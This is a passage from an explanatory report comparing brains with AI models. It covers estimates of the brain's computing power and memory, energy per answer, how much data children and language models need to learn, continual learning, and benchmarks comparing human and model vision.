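Human neurons may raise the figure again. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that human pyramidal neurons in the upper layers of the cortex have an average of 11.6 millimetres of dendrite, compared with 5.5 in rodents. Human cells are also harder for deep networks to imitate than a rat's, according to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*. The networks in all these experiments imitated simulated neurons, because nobody can yet record every input to a living one.

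A machine may not need complex neurons if it can have a larger number of simple ones. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) describes networks in which researchers can separately adjust the number of neurons, the complexity of each and the connections between them. Training these networks to predict text and to add spoken digits revealed trade-offs between the three. The complexity of single neurons is therefore a good reason to doubt the low end of the spike-count estimate, which allows one FLOP for a synapse and little more for a neuron, but a weak reason to expect 10²¹.

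### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most newer figures are based on the old ones. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation that forecasters use, raises this to 10²⁴ FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ a second, on the grounds that the brain is very efficient. It allows for a hundredfold error in either direction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. These papers draw on much the same literature, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

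Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, estimate a much higher maximum of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Their other maximum estimate is 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They simulated small groups of neurons arranged in a sphere, and argue that the brain stores information in long, repeating patterns of spikes.

The inputs are in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which arrives at the same two totals. The lower one allows up to 10,000 FLOP per spike and has all 86 billion neurons firing 2,000 times a second, the fastest rate physically possible:

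8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 2,000 × 10,000 = 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

At Carlsmith's rate of one spike a second, the same formula gives 8.6 × 10¹⁴, less than his central figure. The higher total assumes that the brain works through its entire stored memory every 50 milliseconds. Neither assumption describes how a working brain behaves, so these numbers don't justify raising the estimate.

Counting smaller parts can give a much higher estimate. *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* counts proteins and ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, as computing units. This gives at least 10⁷ units per cell and 10¹⁸ in the brain, before multiplying by how often each one acts. Carlsmith responds to such estimates that a process inside a cell can affect a task only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. If a simple model reproduces those signals, it can leave out most of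 the chemistry.

Copying a particular brain is harder than building a machine that can do the same tasks. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) cites requirements of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for emulation, depending on the level of biological detail. It estimates that a moderately detailed human brain model, with five compartments per neuron, would need a cluster about as capable as xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can in theory perform more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive could reduce the computing power needed by a factor of a hundred or more. The model still could not form new memories, because it leaves out long-term changes in the synapses.

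### How much a brain can store

The usual estimate of the brain's memory multiplies the number of synapses by the number of bits in the strength of each one. In 2015 Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus and concluded that each could hold at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish 2⁴·⁷, or about 26, strengths. Other estimates collected by Carlsmith go as low as a quarter of a bit. The range is therefore wide:

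- Low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.25 bits ≈ 3 terabytes
- Middle: 10¹⁴ synapses × 5 bits ≈ 63 terabytes
- High: 10¹⁵ synapses × 5 bits ≈ 630 terabytes

Cook uses the middle inputs but rounds the product down to 50 terabytes. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives 1,000 terabytes and mistakes Bartol's 4.7 bits for 4.7 distinguishable strengths, which would be only 2.2 bits. Ma and Guo's estimate is again the outlier, at 7.5 million terabytes. They count the possible repeating patterns of spikes, which gives a theoretical maximum that no experiment has shown a brain can use.

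Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, nearly twice the low estimate of the brain's storage capacity and about a tenth of the middle estimate. The comparison is loose because both figures measure storage space, which may exceed the information stored. A model may keep much of its ability when engineers round its parameters to fewer bits, and the brain may not fill its capacity. The middle estimate is about 16,000 times the 4 gigabytes that a person would take in over a century at 10 bits a second.

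These figures understate the memory a simulated brain would need, because it also has to record which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits (log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰)), seven times as many as storing the synapse's strength. Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights for his simulation of a large brain model, so his program regenerated the model's anatomy at every time step.

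It's also possible that memories aren't stored in synapses. Cook lists several objections to the standard view that they are. Most dendritic spines in the hippocampus, the small bumps on which synapses sit, last about two weeks, whereas memories can last a lifetime. Fruit fly larvae that learn to avoid an odour still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook suspects that lasting memories are stored in the patterns of active genes in the cell nucleus. His mechanism is speculative, but if some memories do survive outside the synapses, the usual method of multiplying the number of synapses by the storage in each measures the wrong thing.

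### Chips and energy

The figures for Colossus work out at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. One chip therefore matches Carlsmith's central figure. By Nvidia's specifications it draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. The table shows how many H100s each estimate would require if they ran at full speed:

| Estimate for the brain | FLOP/s | H100 chips | Power |
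|---|---|---|---|
| Spike count, low | 10¹³ | 0.01 | 7 watts |
| More likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 700 watts |
| Spike count, high | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 70 kilowatts |
| Spheres of neurons, higher maximum | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | 6,240 | 4.4 megawatts |
| Unlikely to be exceeded | 10²¹ | 1 million | 700 megawatts |

Colossus as first built had enough computing power for every row of the table except the last, which requires ten times more. Chips and clusters have become more powerful since then, so a lack of raw computing power is unlikely to be what separates the machines of late 2026 from the brain.

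The brain's energy efficiency is less certain than people often suggest. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* points out that a brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer. But a supercomputer also does far more arithmetic than most estimates attribute to a brain. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does 35 times as much per joule as an H100. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s it does 3,500 times as much per joule, and at 10¹³ the H100 does nearly three times as much per joule as the brain.

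Ma and Guo argue that the brain is close to the physical limit of energy efficiency. They calculate a Landauer minimum of 2.37 watts for their model, and the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, so they put its efficiency at 79%. They base the minimum on the same maximum estimates as their FLOP/s figure, so if those estimates are far too high, the minimum is too. Carlsmith cites an older calculation by Laughlin and colleagues, which found that synapses and cells use between 10⁵ and 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum.

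The energy of a single answer is easier to estimate. Kimi K3 needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ operations. An H100 at full speed would finish in a tenth of a second and use 70 joules. If the chip reaches only a tenth of its peak speed, a reasonable guess for a model producing text, the answer uses about 700 joules, as much energy as a brain uses in 35 seconds.

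A person typing the same 2,000 characters at the average speed of 51 words a minute would need nearly eight minutes, during which the brain alone would use 9,400 joules. The model may well use less energy than the writer for short answers. It loses that advantage if it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, which would use about 14,000 joules on the same assumptions. None of these figures includes cooling or training.

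### Why equal FLOP/s does not mean equal ability

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the clearest evidence that computing power isn't enough to simulate a brain. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. A simulation of its nervous system fits easily on one modern chip, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and models now reproduce some of the worm's behaviours. In 2020 Carlsmith noted that nobody had built a model that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations. Researchers lacked the software, meaning knowledge of what each neuron does with its input.

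Better measurements may not be enough to explain how the brain processes information. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, an early microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. The methods revealed interesting structure but failed to explain how the chip processes information.

Memory bandwidth is another reason two machines with equal FLOP/s can perform very differently. To produce one token, a chip has to fetch every active parameter from memory, and it uses each one for only two operations. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If it serves a single user and stores each parameter in one byte, it spends over 99% of its time waiting for memory. Companies reduce this waiting by serving many users at once, so that the chip uses each fetched parameter for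 more operations. The problem is smaller in a brain because synapses both store the connection strengths and apply them.

Computers' processing power has grown faster than their memory for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with the American supercomputer El Capitan, which has about 42,000 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory. Links between chips have improved even more slowly, and memory and these links now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does.

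Training an AI system can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith describes an image classifier that uses 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a photograph but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 10²⁵ to train, according to an estimate cited in *GATE*.

On these figures, training GPT-4 took ten times the computation a brain performs in 30 years, yet GPT-4 still lacked many of an adult's abilities. If the brain's true figure is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the brain has instead done ten times as much computation as GPT-4's training. The brain uses less energy under either estimate. Thirty years at 20 watts comes to 1.9 × 10¹⁰ joules, whereas 10²⁵ FLOP would take at least 7 × 10¹² joules on H100s, about 370 times as much, though millions of people can then use the trained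 model.

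## How much data people and models need to learn

Training a large model may take a similar amount of computation to thirty years of brain activity, but the model gets far more words than a person does. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children hear 100,000 to 1 million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by age three. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite a figure of about 50 million by age five, when children process grammar much as adults do. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) extrapolates to a total of 100 million to 1 billion words by age 13.

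Companies rarely disclose how much data their frontier models use. One recent developer that does is the maker of Motif 3, whose technical report, *Motif 3* (2026), gives about 12.5 trillion tokens. Dividing this by the words a child hears gives the following ratios:

| Age | Words heard | Motif 3's tokens per word heard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4–40 million | 300,000–3 million |
| 5 | about 50 million | 250,000 |
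| 13 | 100 million–1 billion | 12,500–125,000 |

The table counts each token as one word. This is only roughly right, partly because Motif 3 merges some common phrases into a single token.

These ratios do not measure sample efficiency, because the two learners end up with different skills. Much of Motif 3's training data was meant to teach it things no five-year-old can do, such as writing software or proving theorems in English and Korean. A fairer test is to give a model as many words as a child hears and see what it learns.

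### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun objects to counting words at all. He ran AI research at Meta for 12 years and now heads AMI, a company building models of the physical world. In an interview published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he compared the data reaching a child's visual cortex with the text used to train a language model:

- Child: 16,000 waking hours by age four × 3,600 seconds × 20 megabytes/s ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes
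- Text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

On these figures, the child has received about 50 times as much data. But by 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun was putting both the child's visual data and all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes. This implies that the child receives less than 2 megabytes a second, a tenth of his earlier rate. Zheng and Meister's figure for the capacity of the optic nerve works out at 25 megabytes a second for two eyes, so the optic nerves could carry data at his earlier rate, but only for ideal input.

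The bigger problem is that a byte of video carries much less information than a byte of text. A child staring at a wall for a minute receives 1.2 billion bytes at LeCun's original rate and learns almost nothing from them. If the child takes in 10 bits a second, Zheng and Meister's figure for deliberate behaviour, the total by age four is only 72 megabytes. Text is redundant too, but much less so. At Shannon's 1 bit per character, 10¹⁴ bytes of English shrink to about 12 terabytes, which is 170,000 times the child's 72 megabytes. Removing the redundancy therefore restores a gap about as wide as the one in the word counts.

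The estimate of 72 megabytes may well be too low, because it leaves out anything a child absorbs without acting on it. But counting the raw visual stream certainly gives too high a figure, since people born blind receive none of it and still learn to talk, reason and find their way around a house.

LeCun accepts that video is redundant. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he even places discarding unpredictable detail "at the root of intelligence", which makes the number of bytes received a poor measure of what anyone learns from them. His better argument is that video shows things people seldom write down because everyone already knows them, such as how a full cup behaves when someone tilts it. Children can also choose their data by experimenting, which a model trained on recordings cannot do. LeCun describes eight-month-olds who throw toys off a high chair, one after another,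 and watch them fall.

### Language models with a child's supply of words

Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have competed to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For the human baseline, 20 paid people each judged 335 pairs. Individuals scored close to 90%, and their pooled answers scored 96%.

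GPT-BERT, the best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, won the 2024 competition. Its designers trained it both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. A model can therefore learn much of English grammar from fewer words than a child hears by age five.

In the early rounds of the BabyLM Challenge, developers could train models on their data as many times as they liked, because the organisers reasoned that people can return to their memories. Bazin and colleagues note that the organisers gave no evidence for this, and that a child hears each sentence once. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the third round limited entrants to ten passes. No entry in that year's 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, an older model, on language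 tasks. The winner averaged 58.4, and the best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0.

The fourth round, in 2026, added Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the top English BLiMP score in the 100-million-word track was 80.75% in early May. On the smaller track in July, the organisers' own GPT-BERT scored 71.7%, and *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 71.2% for a model with less than half as many parameters. None of these grammar scores passed the 2024 result, though the stricter rules make the years hard to compare.

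World knowledge is much weaker. The EWoK test has models judge which of two scenarios is plausible in a given context, and guessing scores 50%. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) was written, the highest score in the 2026 100-million-word track was 59.54%. This seems to support LeCun, because children learn how objects behave by watching and handling them. However, adding pictures has not helped so far. No 2024 entry beat the organisers' baselines for learning from text and images together, and neither did the only such entry in 2025. The organisers think this may partly be their own fault, because they supplied images in a form that limits what models can learn.

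### Is grammar built in?

These results interest linguists because Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little language to work out its rules from examples alone, so they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. For example, a learner who turns "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question by moving the first "is" to the front gets "is the dog that barking is hungry?" The right rule depends on the structure of the sentence, and children learn it although they rarely hear sentences that would show which rule is right.

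Small language models do badly on the constructions that Chomsky's followers emphasise. Bazin and colleagues compared studies of these constructions and found that a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It did little better than chance on forming questions, and increasing the training data to 50 million words did not help. They conclude that the BabyLM results do not refute Chomsky, although some researchers have claimed they do. The results don't prove him right either, because a different general-purpose learner might succeed where these models fail.

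The models also start with some built-in structure. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little data, the outcome depends mostly on a model's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern that its design, training method and starting values favour. A BabyLM score therefore reflects that bias as much as the data.

These models also don't learn from the same features of speech as children do. In one comparison, a model trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as one trained on an equal amount of Wikipedia. A toddler would presumably learn less from Wikipedia than from conversation.

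In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained one set of models only on speech recorded around children, and another on dialogues written by GPT-4. The recorded speech came from videos of 20 English-speaking families, about 2.8 million tokens, and the researchers kept only test items whose words appeared in the transcripts. The best model trained on these recordings scored 67% on grammar and almost exactly 50% on world knowledge. A model learned about as much grammar from 725,000 tokens of one family's speech as from the same number drawn from all 20 families. The whole collection amounts to no more than a few months of speech in one talkative household, so the low scores partly reflect how little of each child's life the cameras recorded.

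### Why children get faster

Frank's study offers an explanation for part of the gap. He analysed repeated vocabulary checklists that parents of 1,841 children had filled in, in English, Norwegian and Japanese, and fitted a model in which

odds that a child says a given word ∝ (age)^κ

If κ (kappa) is 1, every hour of listening counts equally, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. Frank estimates κ at 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling the child's age multiplies the odds by at least 2¹⁰·⁶, or about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

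Language models do not speed up like this. Frank trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 24 million words of speech to children, roughly a three-year-old's total, and found values of κ around 1. This fits the usual scaling law for language models:

L = E + B/D^β

Here L is the prediction error, D is the amount of training data, E is the part of the error that more data cannot remove, and B and β are constants. Each doubling of D removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable error, L − E, however much data the model has already been trained on.

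Children may speed up because their memory and processing mature, or because they use the language they know to interpret what is new. A child who knows "feed" and "goat" can guess a lot about "ibex" from "let's feed the ibex, it's like a goat". Frank's data cannot separate these causes. The checklists also record what children say, so some of the acceleration may come from better control of the mouth and tongue. That could explain part of a κ above 10, but it could hardly explain why a preschooler needs only a few examples to learn a word.

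### Learning from a baby's camera

Researchers can test LeCun's claim about vision more directly with video from head-mounted cameras worn by children. The first large collection, SAYCam, has about 400 hours of video from three children. Researchers used it to show that a model could learn to match some words with objects, but most of their transcripts came from one child. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much data, from all three children. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) still describes how general such learning is as an open question.

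The strongest result so far concerns vision without language. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 868 hours of video from 34 children, about three months of waking life. During training, the model receives one complete frame and 10% of another taken a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame already shows what everything looks like, so the visible patches of the second mainly show what has moved.

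To find the outline of a cup, the researchers shift one small patch of it in the input and look at which other pixels the model moves along with it. They find depth and motion in similar ways, with no labelled examples. The model achieved the following:

- **Depth:** It judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, better than GPT-4o and other general models from 2024.
- **Objects:** It separated objects from their backgrounds about as well as several systems trained on human labels, though slightly worse than the best.
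- **Simple physics:** It came close to 100% in most categories of a test about what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects.

A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. That is less than 1% of LeCun's 16,000 hours, so this kind of vision needs far less data than his comparison might suggest.

The result also raises doubts about LeCun's preference for models that predict an abstract summary of a scene. He told Fridman that training systems to reconstruct missing parts of images had been "a complete failure". Aw and colleagues' model predicts pixels, yet on infant video it beat V-JEPA2, which predicts abstract summaries. When V-JEPA2 was trained on its usual, much larger dataset, it matched the new model on the physics test. LeCun's objection does apply to longer predictions, because the new model produces a blur when the future is uncertain.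 Nobody has tested whether it can keep track of a hidden object.

The study's results also depend heavily on structure that the researchers provided. Performance fell sharply when they hid equal amounts of both frames, and they wrote the procedures for extracting depth and objects themselves. The tests cover only basic vision, and the researchers assumed that people would score near the maximum on them and did not test any children. Learning what a cup is for, or what it is called, may need much more data.

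### Did evolution do the training?

A common reply to these comparisons is that a baby starts with a nervous system shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so it may be fairer to compare a child's upbringing with the last, short stage of a model's training.

The size of the genome limits how far this argument can go. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, and each is one of four, which takes 2 bits:

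3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

This is the most the genome could hold, and it also has to include the instructions for building the liver and the immune system. The middle estimate of the brain's storage, 63 terabytes, is about 80,000 times larger than the genome's capacity. Parents therefore cannot pass on trained synapses to a child the way a company copies a file of parameters. The genome also could not store anything close to the amount of text used to train a language model.

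But a small genome can build a very good learner. One rule for wiring a patch of visual cortex can serve for thousands of patches, just as the code that defines a language model takes up far less space than its parameters. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution supplied something like their design, with a network, a learning rule and a few procedures for reading out the results, while experience supplied the content. They argue that such a design is compact enough to fit in the genome. Their experiment makes the idea plausible for basic vision but does not show that babies' brains work this way.

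How much the genome's 775 megabytes matter depends on how one counts experience. They are negligible next to LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes of vision, but more than ten times the 72 megabytes that a four-year-old has taken in at 10 bits a second. If Zheng and Meister are right about how little people absorb, people must depend heavily on inherited structure.

AI's counterpart to evolution's long search is the decades engineers have spent trying out designs and training methods, which counts of training tokens don't include. Evolution might therefore explain why a child learns efficiently, but it doesn't make the child any less efficient. An engineer who knew which learning rules the genome encodes could presumably build a model that needs much less data.

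### Learning within a prompt and learning that lasts

Frontier models can also learn from very few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. If someone types that an ibex is a wild goat with long, curved horns and then asks a question about ibexes, the model can use that description in its answer. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the information doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless the software around the model supplies it again.

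Models need enormous amounts of training before they can learn this quickly. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models cannot do so reliably, and cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Even 2.5 billion is more than twice the highest estimate of the number of words a child hears by age 13. A preschooler who learns "ibex" in a day has heard far fewer words, and will still know what it means a month later.

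Changing a model's parameters makes learning last, but it can damage what the model already knows. A model stores many skills in the same parameters, so an adjustment that makes one answer more likely can make others worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) lists the usual remedies, including mixing old examples into the new training data and penalising changes to the model. Over a long series of updates, the model can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn anything new. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, trace this loss to the same interactions between updates that cause forgetting.

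Language models have trouble learning even simple facts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers taught Qwen3 models twenty facts, one after another. Varied examples of a fact worked better than repeating the same sentence. After learning later facts, a model sometimes stopped using an earlier one, although traces of that fact remained in the probabilities it gave to words. Some apparent forgetting may therefore be a failure to retrieve information still stored in the parameters, as when a person has a name on the tip of their tongue.

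A brain faces the same conflict between old and new knowledge and mostly copes with it. Aw and colleagues' vision model gives some reason to think that machines can too. In one version, the researchers trained the model on a single child's videos in one pass, in order of the child's age, shuffling clips only within periods of a day or less. It did about as well as when they shuffled the whole collection. But the same rooms and people presumably kept reappearing, so forgetting was less of a danger than when a model switches from law to chemistry.

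Companies mostly avoid the problem by updating their models centrally every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). Some researchers are trying to make learning more continuous. The system in *CLaaS* (2026) adjusts a released model's parameters using feedback on its work, and retrains the model on stored experiences so that it forgets less.

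For a company, the main obstacle to letting a model learn after release may be that nobody has tested the updated model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of such learning is the loss of certification, because every benchmark result and safety review applies to one exact set of parameters. It proposes restricting updates so that the numbers in the released file stay the same. Even then, a model that has learned something new can behave differently from the one the reviewers tested.

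## Experiments on perception in people, brains and models

Aw and colleagues assumed that people would score near the maximum on their vision tests. Other researchers have checked such assumptions by giving people and machines the same pictures, videos or recordings. Scores show whether a model does as well as people. Comparing answers item by item shows whether it makes the same mistakes, and brain recordings give some evidence about whether it processes the data similarly. A model can match people in one of these respects but not the others.

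### Labelling photographs

The best-known image-recognition contest of the 2010s used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. A system had to sort new photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among its five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2015) based its human baseline mainly on one person, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. After practising on 500 images, he got 5.1% of another 1,500 wrong. A second person, who had practised less, got 12% of 258 images wrong.

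In February 2015 He and colleagues at Microsoft described a network with an error rate of 4.94%, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. This was the first result below Karpathy's, but his figure comes from so few images that its 95% margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.051 × 0.949 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 0.011

So the network had matched Karpathy, and later that year another Microsoft network clearly beat him, with an error rate of 3.57%. But "human-level" here meant as good as one practised person at a task that hardly anybody does. The contest also suited machines, because the categories included more than a hundred breeds of dog. Karpathy had to learn these for the test, while the networks had trained on hundreds of examples of each.

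### Texture and distorted pictures

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) investigated which visual cues might explain these scores. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and had people and networks classify them into 16 categories. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard network of the period.

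The training pictures were the main cause, because surface texture is usually enough to label an ordinary photograph. The researchers repainted the training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. After training on these pictures, the same network chose shape 81% of the time.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), by Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, tested people and networks on photographs degraded in 12 ways, for example by lowering the contrast or adding noise. People recognised the degraded photographs much better than networks trained only on clean ones. A network trained on one kind of distortion could beat people at that kind, but it did not get better at other kinds. For example, training on black and white specks did not help with grey static, although the two look much alike to a person.

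Training on more data closed much of this gap. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models beat people on most of the sets. Some of these models had trained on up to a thousand times as many images as the standard networks. However, people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so the study compared the models with what people can see at a glance.

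AI networks are still weak at recognising objects from their outlines. In September 2026, a team led by Biyu J. He of New York University reported in *iScience* that more than 200 networks did worse than people when only an object's overall shape was available, according to *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026). The team varied shape, texture and internal detail separately. n-tv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (2026) gives the example of a cat, which people reliably recognise from a rough silhouette. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) mentions that networks labelled cats as a crossword puzzle.

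Tests of existing networks can't establish Voss's claim that the gap is structural and can't be fixed, and the repainting experiment shows that training can change how much a network relies on shape. In 2023 Google's ViT-22B, a much larger vision model, chose shape over texture 87% of the time on cat-and-elephant pictures. But a model that does well on these pictures could still fail to recognise an object from its shape alone, which is harder than preferring shape when texture is misleading.

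### Counting, tracing lines and judging space

Models that take both pictures and text can answer questions about a scene as well as label it, and their answers exposed different weaknesses. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) set 388 questions that need almost no language or knowledge. The tasks include following a line through a tangle, finding the matching shape and counting the blocks in a stack. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%, while the best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%.

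The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points, or four questions. All the children came from one school, so their scores are only a rough guide.

Some of the models' mistakes would be obvious to a child. One picture shows three pieces of rubbish, each joined to a bin by a winding line. Gemini switched lines where two of them crossed, so it matched the plastic cup to the apple core's bin. It solved 30% of the mazes, while adults solved 95%. It counted a stack of blocks correctly 20.5% of the time, while adults did so 100% of the time. Chen and colleagues think the models turn a picture into something like a verbal description, which loses the exact course of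 a curve. They base this partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect how a model reached its answer.

Scores on this test rose quickly. NVIDIA lists a score of 85.7% for Kimi K3, so at least four-fifths of the January gap has closed. Kimi's score and the adults' score come from different conditions, because only Kimi could write and run Python programs while working.

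In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, the broadest comparison of late 2026, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra and five other models on 55 existing tests. The table gives their results for tasks with a human score. Astra was the best model in every row except video, where Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was best.

| Task | People (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.0 | 98.1 |
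| Documents and charts | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| Spatial relations in two dimensions | 95.8 | 96.0 |
| Three dimensions and multiple views | 94.1 | 89.6 |
| Telling similar things apart | 96.5 | 86.1 |
| Counting | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Visual recognition | 98.9 | 77.0 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 95.0 | 73.8 |
| Understanding video | 82.6 | 75.6 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 82.0 | 23.8 |

On these tests, the gap between models and people has closed for reading text, interpreting charts and judging two-dimensional relations. It is fairly small for reasoning about three dimensions and multiple views, but still wide for finding a described object in a 3D scene, for recognition and for specialised images. Each test's human score comes from a different group of people, so a difference of a point or two is not meaningful.

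Counting scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. Astra scored 82.7% in this comparison but only 27.5% on the counting questions in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), even though models had three attempts at each question and needed only one right answer. A typical question is how many eggs three trays can hold. The researchers included a question only if three people had answered it correctly, then removed those that were easy for models.

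Astra scored 65.6% overall on the remaining 2,876 questions. People have no comparable score, because the selection guarantees that three people answered every question correctly. The result shows that many questions are still easy for people and hard for the best models. Because the set leaves out cases that are easy for models, the score doesn't measure how often a model would miscount the eggs in an ordinary kitchen.

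*Give the Model a Finger* (2026) varies the number of objects directly. Every model became less accurate as the number rose, and tools for marking objects hardly changed this. Two models still got at least 80% right with up to 60 objects. Several others did worse on six or seven objects than on eight to ten, which would be odd if they were counting one by one. They may instead have been matching the arrangement of objects to familiar patterns.

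When a task is hard to do in one look, people usually look again. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 17 such tasks, including tracing a rope through a tangle and naming the labels along it. A program drew random curves and shapes, so that no short description could capture them, and an image generator turned the drawings into realistic photographs. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 questions. GPT-5.5, the best model in July, got nine right, or 10.6%.

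A person looks back at the rope repeatedly, guided each time by what they have just seen. A model's vision encoder usually converts the picture to tokens once, before any reasoning starts. The model can still draw on different image tokens as it reasons, so something like a second look is possible, but more reasoning barely improved the scores. Agents that wrote their own image-analysis programs did better, scoring up to 50.6%, though they often failed to detect when a program had misread the photograph. Zhang and colleagues tested models released before GPT-6 Astra, whose results elsewhere suggest that the gap is now smaller.

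### What a scene implies, and video

Astra has more trouble with facts that a picture implies but does not show. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested this with 288 images and 234 video clips. Each question has an open answer, which must meet every point of a marking scheme:

| | Twenty people (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 94.1 | 55.6 |
| Video | 91.9 | 51.1 |
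| Questions about people's motives and roles | 89.1 | 46.1 |
| All questions | 93.1 | 53.6 |

Astra scored highest of the 25 models. Kimi K3 scored 25.5%, although it scored 85.7% on *BabyVision*. Without the pictures, Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so the text of the questions alone does not reveal the answers.

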